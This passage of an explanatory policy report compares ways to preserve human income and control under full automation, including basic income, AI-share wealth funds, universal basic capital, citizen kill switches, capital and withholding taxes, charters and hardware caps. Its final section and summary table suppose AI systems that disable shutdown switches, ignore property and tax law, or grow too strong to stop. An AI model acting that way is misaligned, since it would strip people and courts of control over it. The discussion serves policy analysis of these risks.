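Trammell and Ho rank philanthropy last. Robot owners might keep giving to everyone else because each expects the others to do the same, but a falling-out among them could end the arrangement. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. AI companies have nevertheless begun to give. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set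 baseline. At the $1.5 trillion valuation from Anthropic's listing, the first 5 percent would be worth about $75 billion. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the public would own no part of it.

### Basic income

Universal basic income pays everyone the same amount of cash without conditions. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally improved people's well-being and had little effect on how much they work, but no country has adopted the policy permanently.

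Citizens would control the machines only by electing legislators who tax and regulate companies. Those legislators could end the payments in a single budget, and a dictator could end them without passing a budget.

The payments could also lose value even if nobody abolishes them. Suppose a government pays everyone $10,000 a year in an economy that produces $80,000 per person. If output per person grows tenfold and the payment stays the same, the payment's share of that output falls from 12.5 percent to 1.25 percent, and recipients will struggle to buy anything that machines also need, such as land. Growiec and colleagues recommend linking the payment to total income from capital, though they expect capital owners to lobby against this.

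A government could provide food, housing and other basic services directly instead of giving people cash. This would protect them from rising prices but leave them with even less choice.

### Public wealth funds

A sovereign wealth fund owns capital on behalf of a state. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. Such a fund gives a country more control than a basic income does, because the government can vote as a shareholder in companies and collect dividends wherever they move. The fund can also make investments that are closed to small savers.

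The idea of a public wealth fund attracted unusually varied support in 2026. OpenAI proposed one in an April policy paper, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, count OpenAI's Sam Altman, President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and California's governor Gavin Newsom among those who want an American fund financed with AI shares. Altman's version would take 5 percent stakes in six large companies, together worth about $800 billion. Sanders wants 50 percent of the major AI companies, a stake that Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values at $7 trillion.

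Neither fund would pay people much at first. If each fund kept all its shares and paid out 4 percent of their value each year, Altman's would pay about $94 per American and Sanders's about $820. The payments would grow with the companies and could become large in an automated economy, but only if the fund still existed. Hill and Menke say Altman's fund would eventually run out. They calculate that if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose 10 percent a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion over a decade and have no shares left. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose returns now contribute more to the state budget than oil profits do.

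A government could undo a sovereign wealth fund of AI company shares by selling the shares or keeping the dividends for itself. Public ownership could also weaken regulation, since a state that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it restricted it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the AI companies may want a fund partly to protect themselves against regulation. A large fund would also give anyone planning a coup more to gain.

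Countries that import their AI would first have to obtain shares in foreign companies. Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026), but the government has not explained how it would finance one.

### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital would give each citizen income-earning assets, such as shares in AI companies or in a fund that tracks the whole stock market. Citizens, rather than the state, would collect the dividends and vote the shares.

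Universal basic capital could produce exactly the same incomes as a basic income. Suppose one person earns 10 from capital and another earns 190. If the government funds a basic income by taxing capital income at 50 percent and dividing the revenue equally, they end up with 55 and 145. If it instead provides universal basic capital by taking half of all the capital and dividing that equally, their incomes are again 55 and 145. But if a new government cuts the tax to 25 percent, the poorer person's income under the basic income falls to 32.5. Under universal basic capital, a tax cut would not lower her income, and a government that wanted her shares would have to confiscate them openly.

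Growiec and colleagues describe one proposal that would make large companies transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. The amount transferred could depend on a company's sales within the country, so moving its headquarters abroad would not reduce it. They argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate such shares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

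Trammell and Ho argue that if people were given cash and left to buy shares themselves, many might save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Widespread share ownership would also protect people who had bought none, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone.

Under ordinary company law, companies could undermine the scheme by issuing shares without votes or by diluting citizens' holdings with new shares, as in the pump company example. Even with full voting rights, millions of small shareholders would find it hard to vote together. Trammell and Ho mention the possible remedy of letting minority shareholders veto certain changes in company policy.

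### Machines that citizens can switch off

The proposal that would give people the most control adds what Trammell and Ho call "kill switches". Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a device to direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could then stop production to pressure a government or company, much as workers do when they strike. Trammell and Ho present this as an extreme example of tangible control, and warn of immense risks if governments implemented it badly.

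Deciding how much a single switch should stop is difficult. If one citizen could halt a whole supply chain, she could use that threat to extort everyone else, and so could a hacker who stole her device. Many people would have to act together to have a noticeable effect if each switch stopped only one robot among millions. A switch that worked only when, say, a third of its owners agreed would guard against blackmail, but a government could arrest the organisers.

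The switches would also matter less as the stock of capital grew. If capital doubled every year and only the original machines had switches, those machines would make up about 3 percent of the total after five years. To prevent this, the law would have to require a switch in every new machine, and someone would have to check machines that other machines had built. Unlike a share certificate, though, a working switch would still give its owner some power if the courts stopped protecting her.

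### Which taxes would keep working

Governments would have to pay for many of these schemes with taxes. Growiec and colleagues survey the main candidate taxes, assuming that the revenue goes back to the public in equal payments.

| What the government taxes | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, including robots and computing power | Reaches the income that grows with automation | Owners can invest abroad or hide assets |
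| Permits to build robots or computers | Harder to evade, because companies pay before they build | Needs close monitoring |
| Tokens, the small units of text that AI models process | Falls on a very concentrated industry | Raises less and less as AI software's share of income shrinks |
| Land | Cannot move abroad, and its supply is fixed | Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today |
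| Energy | Existing meters can measure it | Probably too little revenue by itself |
| Consumption | Discourages investment less than a capital tax | Falls more heavily on poor people, and misses output that AI systems use for themselves |
| Wealth | Can take more from the largest fortunes | Owners can move it abroad |

Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. In their model, nearly all income goes to the owners of hardware once AI can do every essential task, so a tax has to reach that income to keep reducing inequality. Of the two proposals, only universal basic capital would also change who owns the machines.

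A token tax does worst because it does not cover the hardware. Wossnig also reports a more immediate objection from Dave Friedman, that the price of a token has been falling about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge per token that started at 1 percent of the price would reach 200 percent a year later. AI companies could also redefine what counts as a token.

Wossnig disagrees with Growiec and colleagues about where lasting profit will come from. In his simulation it comes from AI software, because a few companies can charge far more than their costs, while competition drives the return on machines towards zero. The disagreement is largely about competition. When Wossnig lets rival AI models push prices down, the software profit disappears, and foreign ownership of the country's capital falls from 69 percent towards zero. Governments cannot yet know how much AI companies will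 compete on price, so taxing all income from capital, including software profits, would be safer than taxing only robots or only tokens.

### When profits and factories move abroad

A company that rents AI from a foreign firm can deduct the licence fee from its taxable profit, so ordinary corporate tax misses most of that money. Under a withholding tax, the company hands part of the fee to the government before sending the rest abroad. Wossnig compared the withholding tax with two other taxes in his simulation of a country that imports its AI.

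| Tax | Revenue as a share of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI companies' revenue in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withheld from licence fees and paid to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The withholding tax reduces foreign ownership most because it leaves the AI firm with the least money to buy shares. Paying the revenue to residents also reduces inequality, but it does not raise the government's net worth, whereas saving the proceeds of the tax on AI revenue raises it from 0.9 to 2.8 times annual output.

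Moving its servers abroad barely helps the foreign firm avoid these taxes, since its customers stay where they are. Recording its fees in a low-tax country helps much more. If the firm can do this easily, revenue from a combination of taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, and foreign ownership rises from 34 to 48 percent. Tax treaties also limit withholding rates, so the 30 percent rate in the simulation may not be available in practice. All these figures depend on an assumed size for the AI profit, so they are more useful for comparing the taxes than for estimating how much they would raise.

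Countries that tax foreign technology companies also risk retaliation. According to Wossnig, the United States has investigated digital taxes and threatened tariffs in response, and Canada and India have dropped their digital taxes. A country could instead support freely available AI models, which would push prices down without a tax, but it would then have no AI profits to tax.

Physical capital can shift between countries quickly, because a company can leave its old factories in place and build all its new ones elsewhere. If industry doubled every year, seven eighths of it would be new after three years. A country that taxed automated capital much more heavily than its neighbours could lose most of its tax base in that time, even if no existing equipment moved abroad. Growiec and colleagues therefore think capital taxes would often require international cooperation.

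### Keeping people in charge of decisions

None of these schemes would stop companies from handing decisions to software. Governments could require human approval for critical decisions, restrict how AI systems take part in markets, or ban AI systems from owning assets. For example, a law could require a named person to approve every new factory the pump company builds.

The more a rule requiring human approval reduces a company's profit, the more the company gains by evading it, perhaps by hiring someone to approve everything without reading it. "Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes strengthening human influence, for instance with AI delegates that represent a person's interests at machine speed.

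Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every American AI company to hold a public charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These directors could object if the others wanted to stop supervising the company's software, but they might not have enough votes to prevent it. The proposal does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether an automated pump maker would need a charter.

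Legal liability gives companies a reason to supervise their software while letting them choose how. Under Jayapal's framework, companies would have a duty to prevent systemic risks, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Liability works less well for harms that cost more than the company is worth. Compulsory insurance would help by charging risky companies higher premiums in advance, but it would do nothing about a catastrophe that left no courts to order payment.

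Competition law could reduce the power of any single owner. Jayapal would forbid a company to own both AI models and the infrastructure they run on, and would ban overlapping boards and cross-shareholdings. With more suppliers, one faulty model would be less likely to stop every factory. But stronger competition could increase the pressure to remove people from decisions, and that pressure drives the production web. Competition authorities might therefore have to let rivals agree on human supervision while still forbidding price agreements.

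All these rules would be easier to enforce if governments knew how much influence people still had. The disempowerment researchers suggest tracking several things:

- AI's share of national income, separately from labour and capital
- the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make
- the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision
- the role of AI in courts, lawmaking and the security forces
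- the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it

Nobody knows what level of any of these measures would be dangerous. Companies could also learn to improve the numbers without giving people more influence, the problem with measurable targets that Christiano described. Regular inspections of a few companies could reveal whether the people who approve decisions understand them.

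### Agreements to slow down

Companies and countries would have less reason to cut people out if their rivals had to slow down too. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and colleagues (2026) in which countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones and cap the total number of robots and computers. Companies would buy and trade permits to build them, and citizens would receive the revenue as a dividend.

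If the cap let industry grow by 10 percent a year, industry would double in about seven years instead of one. Governments would have more time to notice rising land prices or a dangerous concentration of power. The countries that issued the permits would need to inspect one another's zones, and each would be tempted to build secretly. The officials who allocated the permits would also gain a great deal of power.

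Two American bills would pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a federal safety review is in place. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the bills cover systems whose training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The pause would delay full automation in the United States, but it would not bind other countries or directly limit robots or factories.

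### What had become law by the end of 2026

None of the American federal proposals described here appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. Jayapal's charter was a framework without a bill, and the two pause bills were still in committee. Another bill would tax AI tokens and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

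*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists other options for legislators, from water fees for data centres to public ownership of AI companies. Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross receipts of data centres and remove several of their tax breaks. Akin, in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), thinks Congress is more likely to pass parts of the draft than all of it. A narrower plan, to end one tax break for AI data centres, would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $9 per American per year, far too little to replace anyone's wages.

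Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto if every member voted.

The clearest legal changes were local. Akin cites a count in which voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local measures, while Landes reports that about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45. Landes attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Voters can still use such measures to keep automated industry off a particular site, but the companies can build elsewhere.

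Some older policies already do part of what the proposals would do. Norway and Alaska have sovereign wealth funds, and Britain has a 2 percent tax on digital services. No government has given its citizens switches or adopted universal basic capital on the scale that full automation would require.

### What each proposal leaves out

Nearly all the proposals depend on courts and officials to enforce them. If AI systems ignored property and tax law, shares and basic incomes would both become worthless. Shutdown switches might still work if the systems had not disabled them, and limits on hardware could help only if they took effect before the systems became too strong to stop.

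| Proposal | Mechanisms it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Loss of wages | Concentrated ownership, coups, and governments or AI systems that stop the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Loss of wages, concentrated private ownership, companies that move abroad | Coups, governments that no longer serve citizens, AI systems that disregard property law |
| Universal basic capital | Loss of wages, concentrated ownership, some loss of bargaining power | Directors who hand decisions to software, coups, AI systems that disregard property law |
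| Capital with citizen-held switches | Loss of bargaining power, coups, and AI systems that disregard property law if the switches still work | Machines without switches, and accidental breakdown, which switches could make worse |
| Taxes on capital | Concentrated income, and loss of wages if people receive the revenue | Control of companies, capital that moves abroad, AI systems that refuse to pay |
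| Withholding taxes and levies on AI revenue | Foreign or AI ownership that grows through reinvested profits | Profits recorded elsewhere, concentration among domestic owners, AI systems that refuse to pay |
| Limits on delegation, and public charters | Competition that removes people from decisions | Loss of wages, countries without such rules, AI systems that act outside the law |
| Liability | Careless automation and smaller breakdowns | Harm larger than a company's assets, AI systems beyond the reach of courts |
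| Competition law | Concentrated ownership, coups by one company, reliance on one supplier's software | Pressure to automate decisions, which it could increase, and AI systems that disregard the law |
| Measures of human influence | Gradual disempowerment that nobody has noticed | Every mechanism, unless somebody acts on the warning |
| Caps on robots and computers, and pauses | Pressure to automate, rapid growth, physical crowding out | Ownership of existing capital, countries that do not take part, AI systems already strong enough to ignore the limits |
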